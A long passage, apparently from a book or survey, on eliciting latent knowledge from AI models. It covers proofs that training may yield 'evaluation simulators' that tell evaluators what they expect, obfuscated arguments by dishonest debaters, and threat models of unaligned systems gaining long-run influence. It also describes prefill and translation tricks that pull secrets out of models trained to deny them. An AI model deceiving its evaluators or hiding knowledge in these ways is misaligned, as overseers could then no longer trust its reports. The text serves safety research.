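| Mistakes in the ranger's 100 labels | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3, all caused by ice on the lens | 97 | 100 |
| 3, all random slips of the pen | 97 | 97 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

The simulator scores higher in the first case because it can predict the evaluator's mistakes. The team proved that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable label differs from the most probable truth. On such days, an agent earns the highest expected score by giving the wrong label. A sufficiently capable agent also has an accurate picture of the world, so its best guess about the weather differs from that label, and it is saying something it doesn't believe.

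Random mistakes give the simulator no advantage, because nobody can predict them and both reporters do best by giving the true answer. Even frequent mistakes can be harmless under this definition. If ice fools the ranger on 40% of clear, icy mornings, a model that knows the sky is clear is still most likely to match her label by answering "clear". If ice fools her on 60% of them, the model is more likely to match her label by answering "snow".

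But this result applies only to agents with the best possible score, and a real model that stops at 97 may be honest. A model could also score 100 by answering dishonestly only on three days it has memorized, and it might still be honest on every new day. To rule this out, we have to assume that the model would keep matching the ranger's labels under conditions that did not occur in training.

If the lens stays clear throughout training, both reporters score 100. They give different answers only when the lens ices over the following winter. The team's own example is a model that learns to detect faulty code from engineers' labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model could have learned to predict what an engineer would say, and it would then approve code with a fault too subtle for an engineer to notice.

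The proof for correct labels starts from a more general result about goals. Suppose two goals favour exactly the same policies under all the training conditions, but under some other condition, pursuing the second goal does very badly by the standard of the first. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere also behaves perfectly by the standard of the first goal in training, so a method that may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training may produce this one. Outside training, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

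An honest agent says what is true, while an evaluation simulator says what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator is always right in training, both agents give the same answers there, even if they would give different answers in other cases where she is wrong. Training may therefore produce the simulator instead of the honest agent. Christiano and colleagues had made much the same points informally in 2021.

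### "May" and "will"

The result for correct labels is that training *may* produce the simulator. It doesn't establish how likely this is, and it would hold whether training produced the simulator in one run in a million or in almost all of them. A village that somehow knew the probability was one in a million would have good reason to trust its weather reporter, though it wouldn't have a guarantee.

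The theorem also assumes that the training method is indifferent between the two reporters. The team defines this to mean that, for all the developers know, the method may output either one. A real method's inductive bias may still favour honest models, but the developers can't infer this from perfect scores.

### Capability and consequences

The reassuring result that capable agents are truthful when they are honest depends on much stronger assumptions. The agent has to do well under every shift that changing the diagram's variables can produce, and real models often fail in unfamiliar conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes the 2024 result as covering agents that adapt to a sufficiently large set of shifts. It also proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without learning how its actions change the world from one state to the next. A model that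 has only ever had to get the next step right might therefore have no knowledge of long-run consequences to elicit.

The underlying mathematics also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that its score depends on. This is reasonable for a weather reporter, since saying it is snowing doesn't make it snow. The assumption fits the energy minister's advisory model poorly, because the model's answer could decide whether the country hands over its grid. Other researchers have since partly extended the mathematics to such cases.

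The impossibility proof requires only that a capable evaluation simulator could exist and that training would not select against it.

### If the model has no word for flourishing

The team also assumed that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the real diagram, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The model may be wrong about the probability of snow, for example, but it has a variable for snow. These assumptions exclude ontology mismatch, where a model represents the world in concepts that don't match human ones.

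For flourishing, this assumption sets aside much of the difficulty. The advisory model might forecast the country's future using the internal quantity q and thousands of others like it, and have no variable for "the country is well placed to flourish". The definition of honesty compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. If the model gives none, the definition doesn't determine which answer is honest. The team acknowledged this and asked what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's world model.

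This doesn't weaken the impossibility result. A training method that guaranteed honesty in general would have to guarantee it in the easy case where people and the model share every concept, and the team proved that an indifferent method can't. But a method that avoids this limit could reliably produce models that report the weather honestly and still be no help with flourishing.

The definition also creates a problem for the minister, whose decision depended on whether to believe her staff's 2% or q's 12% for the chance of losing control of the grid. If she asks the model whether the country will lose control, the honest answer is "no" at either figure, because "no" is more probable. She would have to ask for the probability itself. The team chose this definition because today's language models usually state facts rather than report probabilities, and they noted that other readings of a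 question would need a different definition.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if developers design the training method to favour honest models. The penalties on complexity and computation described in the previous section were attempts to do this, but the Alignment Research Center found cases where each could favour a dishonest model.

The theorem covers training that scores only behaviour, so another way out is to use feedback from inside the model. If trainers could read the model's belief about the summit directly, they could reward it for reporting that belief, even on days when they didn't know the weather themselves. They would still have to distinguish that belief from the model's prediction of the ranger's label.

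The theorem also requires the evaluator to be wrong somewhere outside training. A better evaluator makes fewer mistakes there, but the proof still holds if even one remains.

Alex Flint had reached a similar conclusion informally in his 2020 *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. He described machine learning as an unusual way of building things, in which engineers define a large space of possible designs, set up a test, and search for a design that does well on it. He compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of various shapes and a separate department sends back only a score for each. The method works well when it is easier to recognize a good design than to produce one, as with programs that tell cats from dogs. But Flint argued that nobody can recognize honesty from inputs and outputs alone. People would have to look inside the model and see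 that it was honestly searching for an explanation and honestly reporting it.

He considered Christiano's essay a "fairly general and compelling knock-down" of the whole approach. The 2026 theorem supports his narrower point that a good score can't establish honesty. It doesn't support the broader verdict, because it doesn't rule out that some training methods have a helpful bias.

Flint wanted more of AI to be designed from first principles, as aeroplanes and toothbrushes are. Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI and that there were no competitive designs to imitate. His main reason for optimism about design was that AI systems might eventually do the designing. In the meantime, he preferred to prepare for the worst that search might produce, but said he would switch to design if search looked hopeless enough.

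Others doubted that design would solve this problem. One commenter pointed out that even if people understood every part of a system at the start, it would become more like a black box once it had read a book. Another, who was working on an architecture with a legible, hand-written learning algorithm, said that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem there. These are good objections, because the knowledge people want to elicit is mostly learned, and people can understand how a system learns without knowing what it has learned. Flint replied that he mainly wanted design to help build the basic architecture, which would probably still use search internally.

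### A predictor with no stake in its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both what the model learns from and how it reasons. The proposed system estimates the probability that any given statement is true. The paper calls it disinterested because training never rewards it for what happens after people see its predictions. For example, it may predict that a warning would cause a panic, but training doesn't reward it for causing or preventing one.

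Before training, a program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. In the village, the ranger's log would become "the ranger reported snow on 4 January". "It snowed on 4 January" is a separate statement, which nobody has labelled true or false. People can therefore ask the system separately what the ranger would say and what the weather was.

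The system has to learn about the unlabelled statements by using them to explain the records. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations, such as "ice covered the lens". Whenever somebody has made a claim, the Explainer must also include the claim itself, here "it snowed on 4 January". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements account for the data. The target probabilities are those given by applying Bayes' rule to a broad starting assumption and the fixed dataset.

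Bengio and colleagues expect the statement "it snowed" to end up meaning that it snowed, because that reading gives the simplest explanation of the data. A single snowfall can account for a ranger's report, the satellite data and twenty skiers' complaints. If the statement instead came to mean "the ranger would say it snowed", it would fit her reports but explain the satellite data poorly.

This argument is reasonable for snow, where there is plenty of independent evidence. But it depends on the true reading being simpler, which it might not be for a predictor as hard to translate as the largest ones Christiano and colleagues imagined. Bengio and colleagues treat their claims about meaning as premises that engineers would have to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates a statement. They don't report such tests, and they specify what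 the rewriting program must achieve but don't supply a finished one.

The design also requires the Explainer, when the predictor relies on it, to state explicitly the unobserved facts that the answer depends on. The predictor gives each statement a probability and uses those probabilities to reach its final answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training would penalize it. The minister could ask for the chance of losing control of the grid, get 12% instead of a bare "no", and read the statements behind the figure.

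She could do so only if the model's knowledge can be put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because internal representations that never surface through the Explainer could contain unstated beliefs. They also allow that the predictor might make deductions in its hidden layers that its answers don't reveal. The quantity q could be knowledge of this kind. If q can't be expressed in language, requiring the model to write down all its reasoning wouldn't reveal it.

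Their safety argument is meant to work without solving this problem. They consider harms that would require the predictor to underestimate danger either in a coordinated way across many questions or by a very large amount. For such a harm, they prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small because training never rewards dangerous predictors for the harm they would do, but they haven't measured either.

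The bound also leaves out harms from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If the Explainer puts the risk to the grid at 2% because it never received the relevant knowledge, that answer might not require any coordination.

Flourishing is a further problem for this design because it is partly a question of value. Bengio and colleagues handle contested value claims by recording who made them, so the data might contain "the minister said that the country is flourishing". They do not guarantee that the predictor would converge on the moral truth, even if there is one, and they argue for its accuracy only on claims that are definitely true or false.

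## Why this threatens iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from the current model, and the next model learns from her answers. In 2020, Christiano thought it unlikely that this could solve alignment on its own, because it would eventually run into knowledge that it never produces. The argument goes like this:

1. Distillation trains the new model to give the answers that the assisted person gave, so it passes on only what she produced.
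2. She can produce an answer only if she can reach it by splitting the question into parts that people can judge.
3. Gradient descent finds some knowledge that has no such breakdown.
4. That knowledge therefore never enters her answers, and the new model never learns to report it.

Using copies of the model as helpers doesn't get round the second step, because the copies learned from people who worked in the same way. Let H be what one person can do in a single working session with her ordinary tools, and let A₀ be a model that can't answer anything. If imitation is perfect, each round replaces Aₙ with

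Aₙ₊₁ = Amp(H, Aₙ),

where Amp(H, Aₙ) gives the answers that a person reaches when she can consult Aₙ. A₁ depends only on H. A₂ depends on H and A₁, and so again only on H. However many rounds the trainers run, every answer is a combination of short pieces of human work.

Christiano supported the third step with examples but didn't claim to have proved it. In the grid example, the minister's staff could split the question of losing control into contracts, suppliers and past accidents and still arrive at 2% instead of q's 12%, because nobody had put the patterns behind q into words.

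In the fourth step, the new model may well contain q, because developers usually start from a model that has already learned from a great deal of text. But distillation trains it to give the assisted person's figure. If she says 2%, an answer of 12% counts as an error, even if it is the better estimate. The argument is therefore about what amplification can bring out of a model, which may be less than the model contains.

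The assisted person could also run gradient descent herself. An early version of Christiano's scheme let helpers run any program on a shared memory, and one such program could train a predictor on past losses of control. She could then report the predictor's estimate of 12%. But her only reason to believe it would be the predictor's record, so she would face the original problem again.

### What an obstruction is

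In 2016 Christiano introduced a term for a barrier of this kind. He first considered whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, a question that amplification handles easily. A model that can't answer it may still be able to report that a litre of water will dissolve 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for both figures can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble, and the next model can be trained to give that answer directly.

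Policy B is reachable from policy A if repeated amplification can turn A into a policy at least as good as B. An obstruction divides the available policies into a lower group and an upper group, such that amplification can't turn any policy in the lower group into one as good as any policy in the upper group, so repeated amplification that starts in the lower group stays there.

Christiano gives a deliberately artificial example. Suppose a person's brain stores a random yes-or-no answer for every possible sequence of ones and zeros, and the only way to learn an answer is to read her the sequence, one digit per second. If each session lasts eight hours, she can answer for sequences of up to 28,800 digits. Nobody can get the answer for a longer sequence, even with a million helpers, because it can't be worked out from the answers for shorter sequences.

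Whether this matters depends on what the answers contain. People can ignore random noise. If the answers contain details of the person's values, Christiano thought the loss was tolerable, because a capable system could still understand that people want to avoid disaster and stay in control, and it could learn the rest later. He was more worried about information on how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because systems that had it might outcompete systems that didn't. Much of the question about flourishing is about which technologies and alliances will turn out to matter, rather than about values, so the more worrying case applies.

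Christiano also gave a more natural example, in which people who have never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, many people must each hold part of the understanding and still write correct sentences about it. Christiano thought this sounded hard but didn't say it was impossible. In 2020 he called the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge an obstruction, which he was still trying to describe precisely.

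### When explaining costs more than learning

Unlike the random answers, most useful knowledge is about a world that people can study. Given enough time, the assistants might discover whatever q tracks, find evidence for it and explain it. Christiano and colleagues considered this possibility in their 2021 report. They generously assumed that amplification, debate or a similar method had produced assistants that honestly do their best to improve people's understanding. They called improving understanding "doing science", and included every ordinary way that people change their picture of the world, such as reading a book or thinking through an argument.

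A safe method is competitive if it achieves about as much as the unsafe system it is meant to replace and takes only a little more computation than training that system. The objection is that explaining everything the system knows might take far more computation than training it did, as in the AlphaFold comparison.

As an invented example, suppose gradient descent uses 100 units of computation to learn 1,000 useful regularities. Assistants could explain 900 of them using 0.05 units each, because they are simple once someone points them out. The other 100 resemble intuitions and take 10 units each to explain. If a method can use at most 110 units and stay competitive, the assistants can explain the simple ones with 45 units and use the remaining 65 on six of the hard ones. The assisted people then miss 94 of the 1,000 regularities. Explaining everything would take 1,045 units, more than ten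 times what the original training used.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in every case, so they needed only one plausible kind of knowledge for which science is much less efficient than gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't have to be more efficient in general, and in this example science is more efficient for 900 of the 1,000 regularities. A developer who didn't need a method that works in every case would want to know which 94 regularities the assistants had missed, and whether any of them mattered for the decision at hand.

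### How a blind spot becomes a danger

Christiano worried that competing systems might not have the same gaps. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he considered AI systems that use their resources to gain influence over the long-run future to pursue their own goals. The assumption is that people with similar resources could "steal", or copy, any such system's strategy by using an analogous one that would give them similar flexible influence. If the assumption holds and people start with most of the world's resources, they can expect to keep most of the influence.

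In his essay on inaccessible information, Christiano called the system's strategy A and the people's version A*. A* doesn't help people unless they can recognize it. Suppose a system whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that A leads to more of them, but people can't tell that A* would leave them well placed to flourish. The system can then use that prediction to choose A, while people have to choose between plans they can't properly compare.

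Wei Dai objected in 2019 that people can't copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the deployed AI would learn from an even smarter system, whose judgments would reflect everything unaligned systems know about which resources are useful. Inaccessible information is a problem for this reply because amplification may not be able to produce that smarter system. In 2020 Christiano agreed with Dai that if unaligned systems recognize a valuable resource and aligned systems don't, or can't connect it to what their users want, developers have failed to build competitive aligned AI.

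Christiano thought that the inability to elicit inaccessible information would become a safety problem under three conditions:

1. People care about inaccessible facts.
2. Using inaccessible facts gives a competitive advantage, as the imaginary company run entirely by A/B tests would discover.
3. Some AI systems can use these facts to pursue ambitious long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing.

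He thought the third condition was easier to meet than it might seem. Aiming an AI at flourishing requires one particular quantity to be accessible, but for danger it is enough that any long-term goal that benefits from accumulating influence is accessible. If there are 500 such goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being accessible, the chance for flourishing is 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 is accessible is over 99%.

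The asymmetry may be weaker in practice because real goals aren't independent, so one obstacle could make all of them inaccessible. A trainer who wants to count the world's paperclips a century from now has to wait just as long as one who wants to judge flourishing then, and can also be misled by camera footage. The threat also requires someone to build a system that pursues the accessible goal, whether deliberately or by accident, and Christiano left the likelihood of that to a separate discussion. He wrote that once all three conditions hold, the problem is real but its size is uncertain.

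Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, suggested another reason to expect the asymmetry. If part of a trained system develops its own goal, it can in effect use information that people can't access. It can act on q without first translating it into a sentence. If she is right, a dangerous goal need not be accessible to trainers.

### Knowing everything the model knows

Christiano calls the property that would close the gap "universality". Roughly, an assisted person is universal with respect to a model if her beliefs on every question that matters already take account of any information the model has. If the minister's assisted staff had this property, they would either arrive at the 12% themselves or know what q tracks and have a good reason to prefer another figure.

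Nobody on the staff would have to understand the whole argument. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, one reader distinguished plans that a person can understand from plans that she can only evaluate by following a procedure with help from AI assistants. The procedure might give a good score to a plan that nobody involved could explain. This makes universality less demanding, and it resembles the way the relativity textbook's authors would have to work. But if the procedure bases its score only on parts that people can judge, it still leaves out q.

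In late 2022 Christiano described a more direct way to keep the helpers from falling behind. Developers would train one network both to propose plans and to answer people's questions about them. Since both jobs use the same internal machinery and data, anything the network learns while planning could also improve its answers. When Gabriel Alfour, then at the AI company Conjecture, asked why a supervising AI should keep up with a planner that had learned to look years ahead, Christiano answered that whatever mechanism improved the planner could improve the supervisor too.

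He was aiming for answers at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, but he said his research focused on cases where this fails because the network understands something about a plan's consequences and doesn't use it to answer questions. Sharing the network makes q available to the helper, but getting the helper to use q honestly is still the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Searching for better beliefs

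*Imitative generalization*, also called learning the prior, aims to give people the benefits of gradient descent in a form they can use. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, developers train a model to predict what people, with AI assistance, would forecast if they changed their picture of the world in a given way. Developers then search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

In the minister's case, the change might be a long set of notes on how institutions lose control of things they depend on. The search would find these notes, without anyone having to do the research, by trying a huge number of versions and keeping the one whose readers would best predict past cases. If the notes captured what q tracks, the staff could apply them to the grid and explain the result. Christiano and colleagues hoped that such a search could find the best picture possible with the computation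 that gradient descent would have used, which would remove the computational advantage. They called the method even more speculative than the others they considered, but assumed for the sake of argument that its technical problems had solutions.

The remaining problem was ontology mismatch. Developers want the search to add to people's concepts without replacing the familiar ones. A vault owner might learn how transistors behave, for example, and still know what a diamond is. But the description of the world that gives the best forecasts may not include diamonds or robbers. The minister's staff might use her notes to predict next winter's meter readings very accurately from ten thousand unfamiliar quantities. But if the notes contained nothing about who controls the grid, her staff could not use them to label examples of losing control.

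Christiano and colleagues thought people could still make progress. They imagined that aliens simulating our universe gave us the simulation's program and a way to run it and watch ourselves on video. It might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but it might take only a few years to find which parts correspond to everyday objects. The right correspondence might "click into place" once somebody found it.

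However, the team wanted to know how people would recognize the right correspondence for any picture of the world a search might produce. Without an answer, people with excellent assistants would be in much the same position as the vault's owner, who might end up training an evaluation simulator. The team called finding this correspondence "ontology identification" and made it a main focus of their research.

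### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

Debate demands less of the person, because the two AI systems build the argument and narrow their dispute until it is small enough for her to judge. In an example from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), one system writes a large change to a program and the other says that a function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to which version of a software library is in use, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code.

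To refute an argument, a debater has to know which part to attack. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to identify the false claim, which requires finding a factor, and no known method can do that quickly for a large enough number. In Barnes's experiments, obfuscation also appeared without anyone designing it.

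A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up debate's main advantage, that debaters have to expand only the disputed part. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep that advantage by changing the attacker's job. The prover still splits its claim into parts, but the other player, the estimator, only gives a probability for each part and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a part, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. In each round, the prover earns more the further the estimator's probability is from the right one, but only if the prover named the right direction. At the end, a person judges one small claim.

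In the prime number example, the estimator knows that one of ten ranges contains a factor but not which one. If all ten look equally likely, it can give each "no factor here" claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one of them is false. The prover can't tell which range has the factor either, so it will probably pick one without a factor, where the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten, the estimator will be off by about 1 point in the next round. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

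Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this game. An estimator that uses somewhat more computation than a dishonest prover can beat it on average, even if the prover obfuscates. An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subquestion and that its argument is stable. They define stability with a number ρ. If each part of the argument is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected it.)

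For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the 400 are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 20% chance that the majority disappears. An argument in which all ten parts must be true is more fragile, and its ρ is 10, the number of parts. If each part has a 10% chance of being false, and never more than one is false at a time, the conclusion is certain to be false.

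Claims about safety often have this second form. The country can be sure of keeping control of its grid only if every route to a takeover is closed, so one open route makes the claim false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise large savings over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. The prover also has to split each claim into very few parts, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 8 to the power of that number, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

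If every efficient way of splitting a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the judge can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. The protocol makes the minister harder to deceive, but if A* is a good plan whose only defence is an unstable argument, she will turn it down, and a competitor that needs nobody's approval can go ahead with A.

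It also can't produce q. The theorem covers problems whose correct answers have a proof that someone could check piece by piece using human judgment. A prover that estimates the risk at 12% but can't break this estimate into such pieces has no argument to offer. Solving obfuscation could therefore leave the problem of inaccessible knowledge unsolved.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler debate protocol with a stronger guarantee, but this limit remains because the protocol handles exactly the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate. The prover-estimator guarantee assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds. The new guarantee is for a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best whatever the opponent does.

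*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of queries a debate requires grows logarithmically with the size of the problem, so a much larger problem needs only a few more. It assumes debaters with unlimited computation. It leaves open, among other questions, what happens when debaters have limits, when the judge is an opaque language model, and when the protocol requires asking people about their values.

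*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version of debate with cross-examination, based on the 2024 protocol. The prover states the probability of each next step in a long computation, and a cross-examiner can stop the prover at any step and have the judge decide that step. This lets a judge oversee a computation far too long for her to carry out herself, but only if somebody has first set it out in steps.

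### Whether amplification is still worth pursuing

In 2020 Christiano still considered amplification by far the best concrete alignment strategy to scale up, and he saw large advantages in starting. It addressed the most obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as differences in speed and experience. But he also thought there was a significant chance that a solution would look completely different and make most of the details obsolete, so he wanted researchers to look hard for conceptual problems that could show early on if amplification was unworkable. He didn't think inaccessible information was a problem only for amplification, because he knew of no approach that had made theoretical progress on it.

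Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, was less convinced that inaccessible information was the main danger. He often thought of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning still works when repeated over long periods, and he found it reasonably likely that AI systems would inherit this property. If they do, the main risk is that a system reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal, and the task is to get AI systems to try to do what people want.

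Shah's view is most convincing for questions that people could settle by thinking longer. The staff might reconstruct q if they had a thousand years to study how institutions fail. The view helps less if they have to decide this year and a competitor's model already has the answer, because then the time and effort needed to reconstruct q matter as much as whether it is possible.

Kosoy was more pessimistic. Amplification relies on an accessible fact, what a person would come up with after some amount of thought, and debate relies on what would convince a judge. Neither is the same as what would achieve people's goals. She argued that even if these substitutes never mislead people, using them reduces performance, because a system whose goal is to make paperclips can apply all its knowledge directly to making them. She thought safety and performance probably conflict inherently, so that any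 method of unlocking inaccessible information would either create a new vulnerability or reduce performance further.

How much such a disadvantage matters depends on whether people lose resources once or fall behind every year. Suppose people start with 90% of the world's resources and unaligned systems with 10%. If people lose 5% of their resources once and both sides then grow equally fast, people keep 89.5% of the total. But if people's resources grow by 8% a year and the systems' by 10%, the two sides have equal resources after about 120 years, and people keep falling behind after that. Lacking knowledge that helps with one decision may cause only a one-time loss, while lacking knowledge about how to predict or invent things better could slow the growth of people's resources every year.

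Kosoy hoped people would deploy aligned superhuman systems long before anyone deployed a transformative unaligned one. Even if the disadvantage remained, people could use that time to set up a defence against later unaligned systems.

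## Experiments on models whose hidden knowledge is known

If the energy minister's staff tried a new technique for getting q out of the advisory model, they couldn't tell whether it had worked, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore test techniques on models whose hidden knowledge they already know. They pick a fact and confirm that the model has it and uses it but doesn't state it when asked. Then they try a technique that has no access to the fact and count how often it succeeds.

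A success rate means little on its own, since a tool that guesses a user's gender correctly half the time does no better than chance. Studies therefore compare each technique with a baseline, such as the accuracy someone could reach by guessing from the model's replies alone, and often with a ceiling, such as the model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If accuracy is 60% at the baseline, 75% with the technique and 80% at the ceiling, the technique has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or three quarters, of the gap.

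Black-box techniques use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box techniques also use its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. One theoretical reason to use activations is that the impossibility proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) covers only training that depends on behaviour.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without using any labels. They turned each claim into a pair of prompts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then fitted a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and chose the probe that minimized

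(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second discourages the probe from answering 50% every time. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.95 to both has a loss of about 1.7. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that, on ten varied datasets, this method did better than asking the model directly.

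But the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair gives an equally low loss, including "the ranger would agree with this". In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. When a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the method could sort statements by whether they agreed with the character. Newer methods, described below, look for agreement among a model's answers instead of a direction in its activations. Canavan and colleagues have since tested both approaches against a wider range of distractions.

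In another early design, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer wrongly when the prompt contained a certain marker and correctly otherwise. Researchers could then fit a probe on cases where the model answered correctly and test whether it still identified the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. *MechELK* (2026) still uses quirky models as a test set, but much of the newer work uses models that deny having the knowledge.

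Roger and colleagues' measurement-tampering benchmarks (2023) were closer to the SmartVault. Several measurements indicate whether something happened, and the task is to separate real successes from cases where tampering made every measurement look good. In most of the newer studies, researchers try to elicit a fact that the model withholds. These studies leave out the difficulty of the SmartVault, where the evidence itself looks fine.

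### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

- The Taboo models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never said it.
- The gender models gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, and claimed not to know the user's gender.
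- The side-constraint model received an extra instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It followed the instruction but would not reveal it.

The training data never stated the secret word or the user's gender. The models inferred these because it helped them produce the right replies, which is also how Christiano expected models to acquire inaccessible knowledge. To check this, the team set tasks that required knowing the secret. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had been told it.

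The team then had a smaller language model, the auditor, guess the secret. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and gave it a question, the model's reply, and whatever a technique had found. The baseline was the auditor's success with the question and reply alone. The test was very hard when the question asked for the secret directly, because a refusal contains no clue.

The most effective techniques were among the simplest. The researchers either wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence, or had the model write the user's next message. These techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and side-constraint models. The secrecy training had probably affected mainly how the models behaved when replying as an assistant, so changing the starting point bypassed it.

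Every technique did badly with the Taboo models on direct questions about the secret. Training had strongly suppressed the secret word in English. Asking for the word in another language noticeably improved the results.

White-box tools helped with the other two kinds of model, but less than having the model finish a sentence did. One tool, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer directly into words, to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activations into many features that are each active only occasionally, so that people can try to label them. When the researchers ran the same tools on models without a secret, the results generally didn't help the auditor, except on the side-constraint task, where the original model could already decode some Base64.

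A model can refuse to reveal its secret without representing it internally, so many refusals contained little for these tools to find. A secret word is easier to detect when the model is using it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the logit lens detected the secret word "smile" around layers 30 to 37 while a Taboo model was writing hints. The minister's staff might therefore learn more by examining the advisory model while it is forecasting than while it is answering questions about its reasons.

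Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to the secret. This made the white-box tools look unrealistically good, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model further on a narrow topic strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can read the topic from this bias. The quantity q would have developed during training on highly varied text and might leave no such bias. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets which arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. They also note that ordinary conversation might be enough to get the planted secrets out of their models.

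### Training one model to read another

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder positions. If h is the oracle's own activation at one of these positions and v is an activation from the model under study, the oracle continues its computation with

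h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the size of h. This adds the direction of v at the same size as h. The rest of the prompt is a question in plain English, such as what the secret word is.

The team trained each oracle on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some were about the words just before or after a passage. The training activations came only from the original model, which had no planted secret, so an oracle could find a secret only by generalizing to a model it hadn't been trained on.

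In Cywiński and colleagues' tests, the oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box technique. A person who trusted its answer would still be wrong about four times in five. For the side constraint, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. It also matched or beat the best black-box technique on two of the three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often gave wrong answers, and they hadn't trained it to say when it was unsure.

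An oracle may also succeed by reconstructing the model's input text and answering from that. To test this, the team trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then had the oracle infer details such as a person's favourite food from activations on a prompt that contained only the person's name. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore recovering information that wasn't in the prompt. However, the models themselves were right more than 80% of the time when asked an open question directly, so an oracle can miss much of what a model can say.

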